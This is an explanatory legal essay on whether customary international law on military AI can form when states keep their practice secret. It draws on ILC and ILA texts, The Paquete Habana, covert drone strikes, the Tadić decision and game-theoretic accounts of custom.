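# Can Customary International Law on AI Form When State Practice Is Secret?

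## What customary international law is and how it binds states

Customary international law is unwritten law that binds states even if they have signed no treaty. It arises when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires, permits or prohibits that behaviour. To find out whether a customary rule exists, lawyers therefore have to look at what governments do and say. This is hard with artificial intelligence because governments hide much of their work with it.

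In early January 2026 US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), the military used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, during the operation as well as in preparing for it. Axios relied on two unnamed sources and could not confirm what the model did. Anthropic would not comment on any operation, "classified or otherwise", and Reuters could not immediately verify a similar newspaper report. Suppose a legal adviser in a third country's foreign ministry must advise on whether states accept a rule about such use, such as one requiring a person to check a model's output before anyone acts on it. The adviser knows a model probably played some part. The military had earlier used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, and may have done so again. But the adviser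 cannot tell whether anyone checked the output or whether US officials thought the law required a check.

Military AI here means AI that armed forces use for military purposes. It includes AI decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets or actions for a human who formally decides, and autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The categories overlap because armed forces now run commercial frontier models on secret networks. In February 2026, Claude was the only such model on the Pentagon's classified platforms. By September, the department was preparing to replace it, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

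States have a motive to classify military AI systems, because an enemy who knows what a system can and cannot recognise can hide from it or deceive it. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, predicts that heavy classification will continue because national defence is sensitive. Patel (2025), reviewing a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, notes that national security agencies do most of their AI work in classified settings. Deeks calls the result a "double black box", because official secrecy surrounds software whose workings are already hard to explain. Some information still becomes public, as in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, where Biddle (2026) drew on military records that a news outlet had to sue to get.

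### Custom, treaties and political promises

Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, is the usual starting point for the sources of international law. Under it, the judges apply treaties, whose rules the states in dispute have "expressly recognized", and custom, "as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". Custom therefore requires both a general practice, meaning what state organs do, say or deliberately refrain from doing, and the acceptance of that practice as law, usually called *opinio juris*.

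The fullest modern account of how to apply the test is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) by the International Law Commission, an expert body that the UN General Assembly created to develop and codify international law. A treaty binds only its parties, whereas a rule of general custom binds every state, including those that did nothing to make it, except persistent objectors. The Commission also recognises "particular" custom, which binds only a limited group of states, sometimes as few as two. The same rule can exist in both treaty and custom. A treaty may write down existing custom or give shape to an emerging rule, and states outside the treaty sometimes begin to follow its terms as law. But when states follow a treaty only because they signed it, their conduct is little evidence of custom.

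Both sources differ from non-binding norms, which are political commitments or shared expectations that create no legal obligation. A government that breaks a summit declaration may damage its reputation or diplomatic relations, but the declaration itself gives nobody a legal claim. General Assembly resolutions are a borderline case. The Commission considers that no resolution can create custom by itself, but that one may be evidence of what states accept as law, depending on its wording, the vote and the reasons governments gave for their votes.

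### Two fishing boats

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *The Paquete Habana* (1900) remains one of the clearest illustrations of customary international law. In April 1898, during the war with Spain, American warships blockading Cuba captured two small fishing boats, the Paquete Habana and the Lola. A federal court in Florida condemned both as prizes of war, and they were sold at auction. On appeal, the Supreme Court had to decide whether custom protected the boats, because no treaty settled the matter.

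Justice Gray, for the majority, traced the practice from 1403, when Henry IV of England ordered his admirals to leave French herring fishermen alone, to a Japanese ordinance of 1894. Mostly, navies had spared boats they could have seized. That alone proved little about law, because a navy may spare fishermen out of kindness. Lord Stowell, an English judge who condemned a Dutch fishing boat in 1798, had called the earlier restraint "a rule of comity only", meaning courtesy. Gray replied that a further hundred years had been ample time for courtesy to grow into law by general assent. His evidence that the rule had been accepted as law included a French prize court's decision in 1801 to release a Portuguese boat based on "the maxims of international law", and the work of treatise writers from several maritime countries. The majority held both captures unlawful and awarded damages.

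Three justices dissented. Chief Justice Fuller could find no established rule of this kind, and he quoted an older opinion that described usage as only a guide that a sovereign "follows or abandons at his will". The majority made the stronger historical argument, but Fuller's worry has lasted. An English writer whom Gray quoted had observed that no state seemed ever to have spared fishing boats when doing so was inconvenient. His observation is close to the later doubt about whether custom affects behaviour at all.

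One item in Gray's list bears directly on secrecy. In 1846, during the war with Mexico, an American commodore ordered his ships not to interfere with Mexican fishing boats. The government did not publish the orders at the time, but Gray counted them, noting that they "evidently became generally known", since treatises reported the American policy from 1853 on. Practice can help make custom only if other states know of it, so the orders could count only because they had become known.

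### What makes a practice general

The Commission asks for practice that is widespread, representative and consistent, but does not specify how many states must take part. Participation need not be universal, but it should include states that had an occasion to apply the supposed rule and reflect the different interests and regions involved. Practice by a few states may be enough if other states' inaction in response amounts to acceptance. Gray's evidence looks rather narrow by this standard, because most of it came from England, France and the United States.

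State practice must be consistent, but not perfectly so. In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, the International Court of Justice rejected a supposed ten-mile rule because some states used ten miles and others used different limits. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the court held that conduct need only be generally consistent with a rule, not in "absolutely rigorous conformity" with it. The United Nations commentaries add that the instances must be comparable, meaning they raise the same or similar issues. This requirement would be hard to apply to AI even if all state practice were public. A program that sorts drone footage and a language model that drafts a plan of attack may both count as military AI, but a state's caution with one is poor evidence of its views on the other.

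Custom needs no minimum time to form. The International Law Commission notes that it has sometimes developed quickly, citing space law and the law of the sea. But the Commission rejects "instant custom", so some time must pass. The speed of AI development therefore does not by itself rule out a customary rule, but enough states would still have to act alike, and enough of them would have to treat the matter as one of law.

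State practice includes statutes, court judgments, diplomatic protests and official statements as well as battlefield activity and the deployment of weapons, and no form automatically outranks another. A state that keeps its weapons secret can still contribute openly to practice through its laws and speeches. Inaction counts only where it is deliberate. If a country has never used a language model in targeting because it has no such model, its inaction does not count as practice.

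Companies' conduct does not count as state practice. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, as Axios reported, while the Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit every lawful use. Anthropic's terms cannot create customary law, however many customers accept them. A government's reaction to such terms is state conduct and might count as practice, but a demand for "any lawful use" does not show what the government thinks the law is.

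Classification also worsens an existing shortage of published evidence of state practice. Wood (2014), the International Law Commission's rapporteur on the subject, recorded in *Second report on identification of customary international law* that governments had remarked that relatively few states systematically compile and publish their practice. By the time Wood wrote, nine states had answered the Commission's request for information on how they approach custom.

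### Acceptance as law

Proving that states follow a practice does not prove opinio juris, which means that they act from a sense of legal right or obligation. Governments almost always roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, for example, but nobody thinks the law obliges them to. The Commission therefore requires a separate inquiry into opinio juris, though one document, such as a court judgment, may be evidence of both.

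Customary prohibitions are hard to establish because obeying one looks the same as doing nothing. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France argued that states had generally refrained from prosecuting foreign sailors over collisions at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, answered that such restraint would create custom only if states had been conscious of a duty to refrain. The same reasoning would apply to a military that keeps a human in charge of every strike, since it may do so because it believes the law requires it or only because it distrusts the software.

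The best evidence of what a state believes the law to be is an express public statement that a practice is lawful, unlawful or obligatory. Conduct that disadvantages a state is also more persuasive than conduct that benefits it. Silence can count too, but only where a state knew of the practice, had time to respond and the circumstances called for a response. The states affected by a practice must also have understood it as being in accordance with customary law. An internal legal opinion may show sincere belief, but other governments can't agree or disagree with it if they haven't read it.

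### Specially affected states and persistent objectors

Some states' practice carries particular weight. The Commission calls states "specially affected" when they are particularly involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the alleged rule, and it regards the extent of their participation as an indispensable factor. For example, nobody could sensibly identify a rule on navigation without looking at coastal states and the states under whose flags ships sail. The Commission warns that the term "should not be taken to refer to the relative power of States", so being a leading military power does not entitle a state to decide the law on military AI. The Commission's example of foreign investment includes both the countries that receive capital and those that export it. By analogy, states that face AI-assisted attacks belong in the group as much as the states that build the systems.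 Venezuela and Cuba, which reported dozens of their soldiers and security personnel killed in the Maduro raid, have a strong claim to a say on any rule about AI in such operations. Identifying a rule still requires looking at the practice of the states that build the systems, and those states classify it.

A state that dislikes an emerging rule can exempt itself by becoming a persistent objector. It must object while the rule is still forming, express the objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it consistently. Some states that preferred a territorial sea of three, four or six miles tried this when the maximum width was moving to twelve. If a significant number of states object early enough, no general rule forms.

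Under these conditions, a state cannot opt out of an emerging rule by objecting in secret. The United Nations commentaries require a state to communicate its objection internationally, not just at home. If a defence ministry rejects the rule in a classified memorandum and quietly acts on that memorandum, the state is not exempt. A state can object without revealing any system, because a clear statement that it does not accept the rule is enough, provided the government repeats it when circumstances require.

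### Does existing law apply, can new law form, can old law change?

People arguing about custom and AI often conflate three questions: whether an existing rule already covers a use of AI, whether a new rule about AI can form, and whether AI practice can change an old rule.

Existing rules often apply to AI without any new practice. The protection of fishing boats limits what a navy may capture, however it picks its targets. The 1900 judgment allows the capture of boats that actually serve a warlike purpose. If a blockading fleet today used secret software to rank boats by how likely they were to help the enemy, and the software wrongly flagged an innocent crew, seizing their boat would be just as unlawful as seizing the Paquete Habana was. Classifying the software would not make the seizure lawful, though it would create a serious problem in proving the breach. The Commission allows some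 deduction of specific rules from general ones, with caution, so it is open to dispute how much detail about AI one can draw from older law.

Establishing a new customary rule is harder than applying an existing one. For example, a duty to have a person approve every target that an AI system proposes would need its own general practice and acceptance as law, unless it already followed from an existing rule. Secrecy is a serious obstacle here because it deprives other states of the evidence they need to see a pattern of practice or take a position on it.

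An old rule changes only when some states depart from it and others accept the departure. England tried something like this in 1798, when it openly ordered the seizure of French and Dutch fishing boats. France protested that the policy was contrary to the usages of civilised nations, and England withdrew the order for good in 1801. The American jurist Henry Wheaton still believed in 1815 that the quarrel had abolished the custom, but Gray reviewed the later record and concluded that it had not. In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice held that courts should generally treat conduct at odds with a rule as a breach, and that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by invoking an exception within that rule. A state that departs from a rule in secret gives other governments no chance to accept the change or protest, so its conduct remains a breach even if several other states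 are secretly doing the same.

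## Why conduct that other states cannot see does not make custom

The rule that secret conduct cannot make custom is not in any treaty. Two groups of lawyers have stated it, one in 2000 and the other in 2018, and their versions differ on conduct that is revealed against a government's wishes.

The later version, in the United Nations commentaries, carries more authority. It requires practice to be known to other states, "whether or not it is publicly available". The International Law Commission found it difficult to see how confidential conduct could help form a rule before other states learned of it. The UN General Assembly welcomed the Commission's conclusions and commentaries.

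The earlier version is section 5 of the International Law Association's *Statement of Principles Applicable to the Formation of General Customary International Law* (2000), written by a committee of this private association of lawyers. It reads: "Acts do not count as practice if they are not public." Taken alone, the sentence looks stricter than the later one. Suppose a government tells an ally in confidence which of its weapons may select targets without human approval. The ally now knows of the practice, but the public does not.

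The committee's explanation removes most of this difference. It treated a statement as "public" once its author had communicated it to at least one other state. Diplomatic protests count for this reason, although governments do not always publish them. The confidential briefing therefore passes both tests.

Sharing a secret practice with one ally would do little to create a general rule, because that ally cannot accept a rule on behalf of governments that don't know about the practice. It could do more to create particular custom between the two allies, for which the International Law Commission asks only that one other state or group of states concerned know of the practice. Allies that exchanged classified rules on AI and treated them as legally binding on each other might therefore create custom whose content other states could not see.

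The two texts differ on secret conduct that is later discovered. The Association's committee gave the example of a state bugging diplomatic premises, which it thought was "probably" not state practice. It also thought that discovery probably does not turn such an act into practice unless the state tries to justify it in law. Under the Commission's wording, the conduct can count once other states know about it, even if the state offers no legal justification. In *Publicity in International Law-Making*, the legal scholar Aronsson-Storrier reviewed the committee's records and found no sign that it had discussed publicity before adopting section 5, and no sources for its conclusions. The committee admitted that it could not always cite evidence of how governments identify the law, because much of that work is confidential.

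A third formula, in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of the customary laws of war, requires practice to be public or communicated "to some extent". A confidential message to the ICRC is enough. Aronsson-Storrier finds this striking because the study excludes undisclosed acts on the ground that other states cannot react to them, and other states cannot react to a confidential message either.

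### Claim and response

The rule follows from how custom grows. The International Law Association describes the typical case as a process of claim and response, an idea it credits to the American lawyer Myres McDougal and his associates. In its example, State A announces that foreign warships may not cross its territorial sea without permission. State B sends a warship through without asking, implicitly claiming that A has no right to stop it. If A does not protest, its silence may amount to a tacit admission that B was right.

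If B instead sends a submerged submarine that A never detects, B has not told any state that it claims a right of passage, and A's silence is not evidence of A's view of the law. Even a hundred such voyages would not help establish the right.

Navarrete and Buchan (2019), in *Out of the Legal Wilderness*, a study of peacetime spying, explain that states that cannot detect a practice can neither help the claim behind it become law by accepting it nor obstruct it by rejecting it. They also cannot protect themselves as persistent objectors. This last loss is the most serious, because an objection comes too late once a rule exists. If hidden conduct could make custom, a state might find itself bound by a rule it never had a chance to refuse.

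Conduct can be lawful even if its secrecy keeps it from contributing to custom. Navarrete and Buchan stress that its legality depends on the rules that already apply to it. An army that secretly uses software to sort radio intercepts may be breaking no rule, even though its secret use of the software does not help create a customary one.

Aronsson-Storrier reports two other grounds on which writers have defended the exclusion of secret conduct. The first is that states share an understanding that actions they deny or conceal do not count. The second is that a state that hides an act presumably believes the act to be illegal. Aronsson-Storrier rightly rejects this presumption, because governments also hide things to protect an operation, to keep a diplomatic quarrel from growing or to save a trading relationship. The reasoning from claim and response is sounder, but it explains only why unknown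 conduct cannot count. It does not settle whether an operation counts when newspapers around the world report it and the state responsible refuses to discuss it.

According to the International Law Association, much diplomacy was bilateral and secret until late in the nineteenth century, and news travelled slowly. Custom has tended to develop faster since governments began to state their positions publicly and at large conferences. Secrecy about AI therefore removes one of the conditions that allowed some modern custom to develop quickly.

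### When silence counts as acceptance

Most states say nothing about most of what other states do, so it matters a great deal when silence amounts to acquiescence. Under the Commission's conclusion 10(3), it does so only if the silent state knew of the practice and was able to respond, and the circumstances called for a response.

A practice usually calls for a response from a state when it harms that state's rights or interests. In a 2008 judgment on a dispute between Malaysia and Singapore over a small island, the International Court of Justice said that "silence may also speak", but only when the other side's conduct calls for a reply. A landlocked country, for example, does not concede anything by staying silent about a dispute over submarine passage.

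A state counts as knowing of a practice if the practice was so widely publicized that one must assume the government knew. Even then, the state may offer another explanation for its inaction.

Lack of official records is a different problem from secrecy. In a 2009 International Court of Justice case, Costa Rica claimed that people living on its bank of the San Juan River had a customary right to fish there for subsistence, although the river belongs to Nicaragua. The court accepted that nobody was likely to have formally documented such fishing in a remote, thinly populated area. It gave particular weight to Nicaragua's failure to deny a right arising from a practice that had continued undisturbed for a very long time. Nicaragua could see the fishing, so its silence could count as evidence that it accepted the right. By contrast, a state that uses a classified targeting system probably keeps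 thorough records, but the states it attacks may see only an explosion.

Spying creates a further difficulty. A government that learns of a rival's secret weapon through an informant knows about the practice, so its silence could in principle begin to count as evidence that it accepts the practice as law. But a protest would warn the rival that somebody had talked. The Commission's allowance for other explanations of silence ought to cover this case, although the government could hardly give its explanation at the time. A careful lawyer would therefore infer little from a state's silence unless the state had learned of the practice in a way it could safely disclose.

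### From secret practice to acknowledged practice

A covert operation can be widely reported. Aronsson-Storrier uses the US Defense Department's definition, under which an operation is covert if it is planned to conceal the sponsor's identity or permit a plausible denial. State practice therefore varies in secrecy: it can be secret, meaning other states do not know of it; an open secret, meaning they know of it but the state responsible does not officially acknowledge it; or acknowledged, with or without a legal claim.

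Aronsson-Storrier would replace the vague idea of publicity with two requirements, that practice be publicly known and that the acting state acknowledge it. The requirements serve separate purposes. Acknowledgement communicates something from the state that acted, while public knowledge allows others to respond. A legal justification makes the claim stronger and the reactions easier to interpret, but Aronsson-Storrier would not exclude an act merely because it lacked one. The three tests give these answers to the question of whether conduct can count as state practice:

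| Conduct | United Nations commentaries | International Law Association | Aronsson-Storrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret practice | No | No | No |
| Statement made in confidence to another state | Yes, among the states that know | Yes | Apparently not, as the public does not know |
| Open secret | Yes | Probably not | No, though debate about it may influence the law |
| Secret act, later acknowledged without a legal claim | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
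| Secret act, later acknowledged with a legal claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Secret practice can move down the table as it becomes known. The American naval orders of 1846 in *The Paquete Habana* did so once treatises had reported the policy. Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007 but officially acknowledged the attack only in 2018. On Aronsson-Storrier's test, the strike could count as practice only from the acknowledgement, so nobody should treat other governments' silence before then as consent to an Israeli legal theory. If a government releases an old internal memorandum from its archives, however, the International Law Association would accept it only as evidence of what the state once believed, not as an instance of practice.

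The disagreement over open secrets matters less than it appears from the table, because neither approach produces a new permission. Under the Commission's approach, a widely reported but unacknowledged operation satisfies the knowledge requirement but usually fails on opinio juris, because the state responsible has not explained whether it thought the law allowed the operation. Under Aronsson-Storrier's approach, the operation fails one step earlier.

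Her approach is nevertheless the more practical one for foreign ministries. When a state acknowledges its conduct, other governments know who acted and that they must respond if they do not want to appear to acquiesce. A newspaper report with unnamed sources is not a reliable basis for either conclusion. The drawback is that the acting state controls whether its own conduct ever counts.

That control is incomplete, however, because other states can respond publicly to an open secret. If thirty governments condemn an unacknowledged attack as unlawful, their protests are acknowledged practice and express a legal view. The attacking state's silence does not cancel them. An open secret can therefore help form a rule against the conduct, even though it adds almost nothing to a rule permitting it.

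### Unacknowledged drone strikes

The most thorough treatment of how covert operations affect law-making concerns the use of force. In *Black Holes and Open Secrets* (2015), Perina, then a US State Department lawyer, examined what happens when a state does not publicly acknowledge an act but accounts of it emerge anyway, perhaps incomplete or wrong. The introduction, quoted in Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)*, begins with a hypothetical killing of a man with terrorist ties in East Africa. Some reporters suspect the United States, whose officials offer no comment, while other sources blame local rivals working for another government. Nobody ever establishes who did it or offers a justification. Perina asks how other states should decide whether the killing was a lawful use of force or a violation of the UN Charter to which they ought to object.

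American drone strikes in Pakistan raised the same questions, though there was much less doubt about who was responsible. The press and human rights groups documented the strikes, and lawyers argued about them for years. But the Central Intelligence Agency would not discuss its programme in public or give its legal reasons. *The Covert Use of Drones*, a law review article, concluded that this secrecy left outsiders unable to determine whether the strikes were lawful.

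Officials then began to speak publicly about targeting. In March 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the American Society of International Law that US targeting, including lethal drone operations, complied with all applicable law. He cited an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and the right of self-defence. In April 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said openly that the United States carried out targeted strikes against al-Qaeda members, sometimes with drones. Neither speech gave the facts of any particular strike in Pakistan.

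Aronsson-Storrier calls such conduct quasi-covert, a term that covers acts a state acknowledges or justifies only in part, justifications that refer to no actual operation, and late acknowledgements. After Koh's speech, other governments could accept or reject his legal claim. A government that objected to self-defence against armed groups on another state's territory could have said so without knowing anything about a particular strike. Its silence about the general claim was therefore better evidence of acquiescence than its silence about any one attack.

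It was still weak evidence, because outsiders could not tell from the speeches how imminent the threat behind a strike had been or whether Pakistan had privately agreed to it. A state may generally allow foreign forces to operate on its territory, so a strike with Pakistan's agreement would have needed no broad theory of self-defence. A third country might have stayed quiet because it assumed consent, and a lawyer might later have misread its silence as support for the broad theory. Aronsson-Storrier concludes more generally that quasi-covert operations leave states unsure when they must react to avoid appearing to acquiesce.

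Perina argues that a government that stays silent about conduct it thinks lawful gives up part of its ability to reinforce or develop the law, and leaves advocacy groups, journalists and academics to supply the legal analysis. Their views are not state practice, but they influence how officials and judges understand the rules. Aronsson-Storrier thinks that this influence varies with the rule. Scholarly debate about an unacknowledged act may help to clarify a vague term such as "force" when a new technology appears. It will do much less to establish a right to strike before an attack is imminent, since states have argued about that themselves. Another danger is that a few experts gain great influence, including some who may advise governments that are already powerful.

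Perina suggests that a covert violation may damage a rule less than an open one, because by hiding the act the violator gives up any value it could have as a precedent. The Commission likewise treats inconsistent conduct as less of an obstacle to a customary rule when the state denies the violation or expresses support for the rule. For example, a government that bombs a neighbour and denies it indirectly confirms that states should not do such things.

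But Perina also holds that unacknowledged conduct weakens the law by casting doubt on whether its rules bind anyone, and that rules may eventually fall into disuse. One denied violation leaves a rule intact, but fifty that everybody knows about and nobody admits would make the denials look like a formality, and other governments might start planning as if the rule no longer restrained anyone. Perina gives no threshold at which denied violations begin to weaken a rule rather than leave it intact, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

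### Legal views that nobody else can read

Discovering the conduct does not reveal the legal belief behind it. A leaked video may show that a drone fired without a human command, but it will not show whether the operator's government thought international law permitted this, thought the law did not cover it, or knew it was breaking the law.

The advice of the government's own lawyers is the natural place to look, but it is often classified. Views differ on how much such advice counts, even in principle. A standard textbook by the jurist James Crawford lists the opinions of government legal advisers among the materials of custom, along with orders to military forces such as rules of engagement. In 2014, Wood put internal memorandums on a provisional list of forms of practice, but cited a warning from an arbitration between Eritrea and Yemen that a memorandum may record only what one civil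 servant felt moved to tell another. The Commission's final list of examples omits internal memorandums. It includes government legal opinions as evidence of opinio juris, but the commentary refers to published opinions and discounts them if the state declined to follow the advice.

That last qualification shows why a leaked opinion should be read with care. It may be a draft, one side of an argument between departments, or advice that a minister rejected. The International Law Association treats a confidential opinion as neither a claim nor a response. But if the government publishes the opinion to support its position, the opinion becomes part of its claim.

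Governments that do speak often avoid the legal question. Navarrete and Buchan found that states caught spying tend to deny the act, "neither confirm nor deny" it, or call it a mistake. None of these answers asserts a right. Denying the act or calling it a mistake implies that it would need an excuse. A state could "neither confirm nor deny" an act whether it had acted lawfully, acted unlawfully or done nothing, so we can infer even less from that answer. Navarrete and Buchan conclude from the International Court of Justice's *Nicaragua* judgment that a new exception to an old rule can emerge only if the first states to depart from the rule put their claim in legal terms.

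For the same reason, non-legal justifications do not help to make custom. A minister may say that an operation saved lives, that every country does the same or that the enemy left no choice, but other governments cannot tell from these reasons, however good, what rule the minister thinks applies. The Commission gives the example of states that compensate a foreign government for damage to its diplomatic property while expressly denying any legal duty to pay. Such payments are not evidence of an obligation, however regularly states make them.

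In a similar case, Obama announced in May 2013 that American drone strikes would go ahead only with near-certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured. His administration presented this standard as a policy stricter than the law required. Other states could see the restraint, or at least the promise of it, but could not count it as acceptance of a legal duty. The same would be true if a defence ministry promised to keep a person in charge of its AI systems "as a matter of policy". Governments can avoid this ambiguity by publishing their legal positions, as some have done on cyber operations, without declassifying any operation.

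### The substitute in *Tadić*

Judges faced the problem of hidden conduct long before classified AI became a concern. In 1995 the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether the tribunal could try Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with crimes against prisoners and civilians. The answer depended partly on whether customary rules on the conduct of war also applied to fighting within a single state. Ordinarily, the chamber would have looked at how armies behaved in civil wars.

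In paragraph 99 of its decision, which Navarrete and Buchan quote at length, the chamber explained why it was difficult, if not impossible, to establish whether troops in the field obeyed or ignored a given standard. The parties to a conflict normally keep independent observers, often including the ICRC, away from the battlefield. They also withhold information about how they fight, and they frequently spread false information to mislead the enemy, the public and foreign governments.

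The chamber relied mainly on official pronouncements, military manuals and judicial decisions. Governments issue such documents under their own names, and other governments can read and answer them. From these, the chamber found that a body of customary rules applied to internal conflicts, including rules that protect civilians and limit the means of warfare.

Its treatment of chemical weapons illustrates the method. Many governments had accused Iraq of using poison gas against its own Kurdish population in 1988. The chamber did not need to reconstruct the attack. It cited the governments that had condemned the use of gas as unlawful and noted reports that Iraq had flatly denied the charge. Iraq and its accusers thus agreed on the rule while disputing the facts, and the chamber concluded that states had reached a general consensus against using chemical weapons in internal conflicts too.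 If the accusations were true, the hidden conduct breached the rule but did not count against it.

This method applies easily to military AI, where outsiders can see even less than they can on a battlefield. An observer who reaches a bombed street may identify the munition, but cannot tell from the rubble whether software proposed the target or how long an officer spent reviewing the proposal. If lawyers needed such facts before identifying any rule, they might wait indefinitely.

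### Law made from words

Lawyers who use the *Tadić* method risk announcing a rule that armies do not follow. A general can sign a humane manual and then order something quite different, and lawyers who are not allowed to see the order will rely on the manual. The problem is worse when the same manual serves as evidence of both practice and opinio juris, because the requirement of a general practice then adds nothing.

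In his 1951 dissent in the *Fisheries* case, Judge Read of the International Court of Justice gave states' words little weight: "The only convincing evidence of State practice is to be found in seizures". By seizures he meant a coastal state's arrest of foreign ships in waters it claimed, followed by a defence of the arrest in negotiation or arbitration. Arresting a ship risks a confrontation, while issuing a proclamation may carry no risk.

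The International Law Association answers that critics of this kind confuse whether a statement counts with how much weight it deserves. Some statements may be easy to make and so deserve little weight, but that is no reason to exclude all of them. Acts can also be poor evidence, as when a minor official arrests a ship without proper instructions. Most of what lawyers ordinarily cite as practice consists of words. The Association adds that Read was discussing claims to territory, where special considerations may apply.

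This reply refutes Read's position but answers only part of the objection, since someone still has to assign the weights. The Commission gives more weight to carefully considered statements by senior officials than to casual ones, and says that how a state interprets and applies a law may matter more than the text. By that standard, a military manual is better evidence than a summit speech, because officers train with it and military courts may apply it.

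The Commission also insists that a belief about the law without any supporting practice is "mere aspiration", and that lawyers must assess all of a state's available practice as a whole. If a leak shows that a government's conduct contradicts its speeches, the government's contribution to a general practice may shrink. But conduct that stays secret is not available to assess. States that openly act against a proposed rule can stop it from forming, as the International Court of Justice found in 1996 when continued reliance on nuclear deterrence hampered a customary ban on nuclear weapons. If states do the same thing in secret, the public record does not show their opposition, and a rule may form on the strength of their statements.

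Whether that result is wrong depends on what custom is for. If a customary rule is supposed to describe how states behave, a rule built on insincere manuals is a mistake. The International Law Association's working definition instead ties custom to practice that creates "a legitimate expectation of similar conduct in the future". Other governments form their expectations from what they can observe, and a state that has publicly encouraged those expectations has little cause to complain when others hold it to them. It could have objected openly or kept quiet, and letting it escape the rule by citing its own hidden violations would reward the deception.

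That is a good answer to the state that lied. It is less helpful to a government that wants to know whether its adversary will keep a human in control, because the adversary's forces may not follow a rule that legally binds it. Aronsson-Storrier observes that custom now depends heavily on what states say, and that better reporting of covert operations exposes the hypocrisy this permits. Each exposure makes it harder to treat official statements as a complete account of what states do.

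Custom built from public statements can also limit secret conduct more easily than it can permit it. Governments readily declare that they spare civilians or keep commanders responsible, which leaves plenty of evidence for prohibitions and duties of restraint. They are much less willing to claim publicly a right to do something they would rather hide. Even when limits form, outsiders may be unable to check whether states observe them.

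## Rational-choice theories of custom and what secrecy does to them

Whether a state will observe a limit that outsiders cannot check depends on why it observes customary rules. International lawyers have traditionally answered that states act from a sense of legal obligation. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner rejected that answer in *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999). They argued that states pursue their own interests, that these interests sometimes lead many states to behave alike, and that lawyers then call the pattern a rule. On this view, self-interest explains the pattern, and a sense of legal obligation adds nothing to the explanation.

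Goldsmith and Posner use rational-choice theory, which treats each state as a single actor that chooses whatever leads to the outcome it prefers. Norman and Trachtman, two of their main critics, also assume unified "billiard ball" states in *The Customary International Law Game* (2005), though they add that a state's preferences may include the welfare of others. Both sides agree that states follow their interests but disagree about whether a customary rule can change those interests.

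### Four patterns that look like law

Goldsmith and Posner sort apparent custom into four patterns, which are coincidence of interest, coercion, bilateral cooperation and bilateral coordination. The tables below use invented payoffs to illustrate each pattern except coercion. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. Higher numbers are better.

In a coincidence of interest, each state would behave the same way whatever the other did. Two navies may leave each other's fishing boats alone because chasing them wastes a warship's time:

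| | B spares boats | B seizes boats |
|---|---|---|
| **A spares boats** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A seizes boats** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

States A and B each do better by sparing the boats, whatever the other does. An observer would see a century of restraint, but it would result from each state's self-interest, not from a rule.

Under coercion, a strong state threatens a weaker one, which complies. The weaker state's conduct may look like obedience to law, but it would change if the threat went away.

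Cooperation is harder to achieve. Suppose each of two states would like to search the other's diplomatic bags while its own remain sealed:

| | B respects the bags | B searches them |
|---|---|---|
| **A respects the bags** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A searches them** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B respects A's bags, A gets 5 by searching and 3 by holding back. If B searches, A gets 1 by searching and nothing by holding back. Searching is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

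Two states that expect to meet again can escape the dilemma, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. The threat works only if neither knows which meeting will be the last. If they did know, both would cheat at the last meeting, so neither would have a reason to cooperate at the one before, and so on back to the first.

In a coordination problem, by contrast, nobody wants to cheat, but each state needs to know what the other will do. Two ships that meet head-on are safe if both turn right or both turn left:

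| | B turns right | B turns left |
|---|---|---|
| **A turns right** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A turns left** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once sailors expect everyone to turn right, the practice polices itself.

Goldsmith and Posner treat cooperation and coordination as bilateral because they doubt that large groups of states can achieve either without help. They concede that game theory allows cooperation among many states, but think "the assumptions required for such an outcome are quite strong and usually unrealistic". On this view, lawyers would be mistaking a collection of separate bargains between pairs of states, along with some coinciding interests and some coercion, for a worldwide rule.

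### Ships, diplomats and territorial seas

Goldsmith and Posner tested the theory on areas that lawyers had long claimed were governed by custom. One was the neutrality rule of "free ships, free goods", which forbade a navy at war from taking enemy cargo from a neutral ship unless the cargo was contraband, such as arms. They found that navies respected the rule when such cargo mattered little to them or when they feared angering a powerful neutral state. When the cargo mattered more, states at war found ways around the rule, for instance by widening the definition of contraband.

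Goldsmith and Posner took one example from prize law, which governs captures at sea. In *The Paquete Habana*, Justice Gray had concluded that sparing fishing boats began as a courtesy and became law over the centuries. Goldsmith and Posner argued instead that the boats were seldom worth capturing, that particular rivals, such as England and France, sometimes agreed to spare them, and that navies seized them when they had a reason to.

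Goldsmith and Posner also doubted that states had uniformly followed the supposed three-mile limit on territorial seas, since some claimed four or six miles and stronger states enforced the limits they preferred. Their best example of real cooperation was diplomatic immunity, which they explained by relationships between pairs of states. Most governments both send and receive envoys, so each can retaliate against a state that mistreats its own.

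Norman and Trachtman object that such histories show only that a non-legal motive is plausible, not how strong it was or whether a legal motive was also at work. Uneven compliance does not prove that a rule has no effect either, since people commit murder even in countries where the law against it affects behaviour. The objection is fair, but it does not prove the opposite view, and Norman and Trachtman admit that they have no data on what states would have done without the rule.

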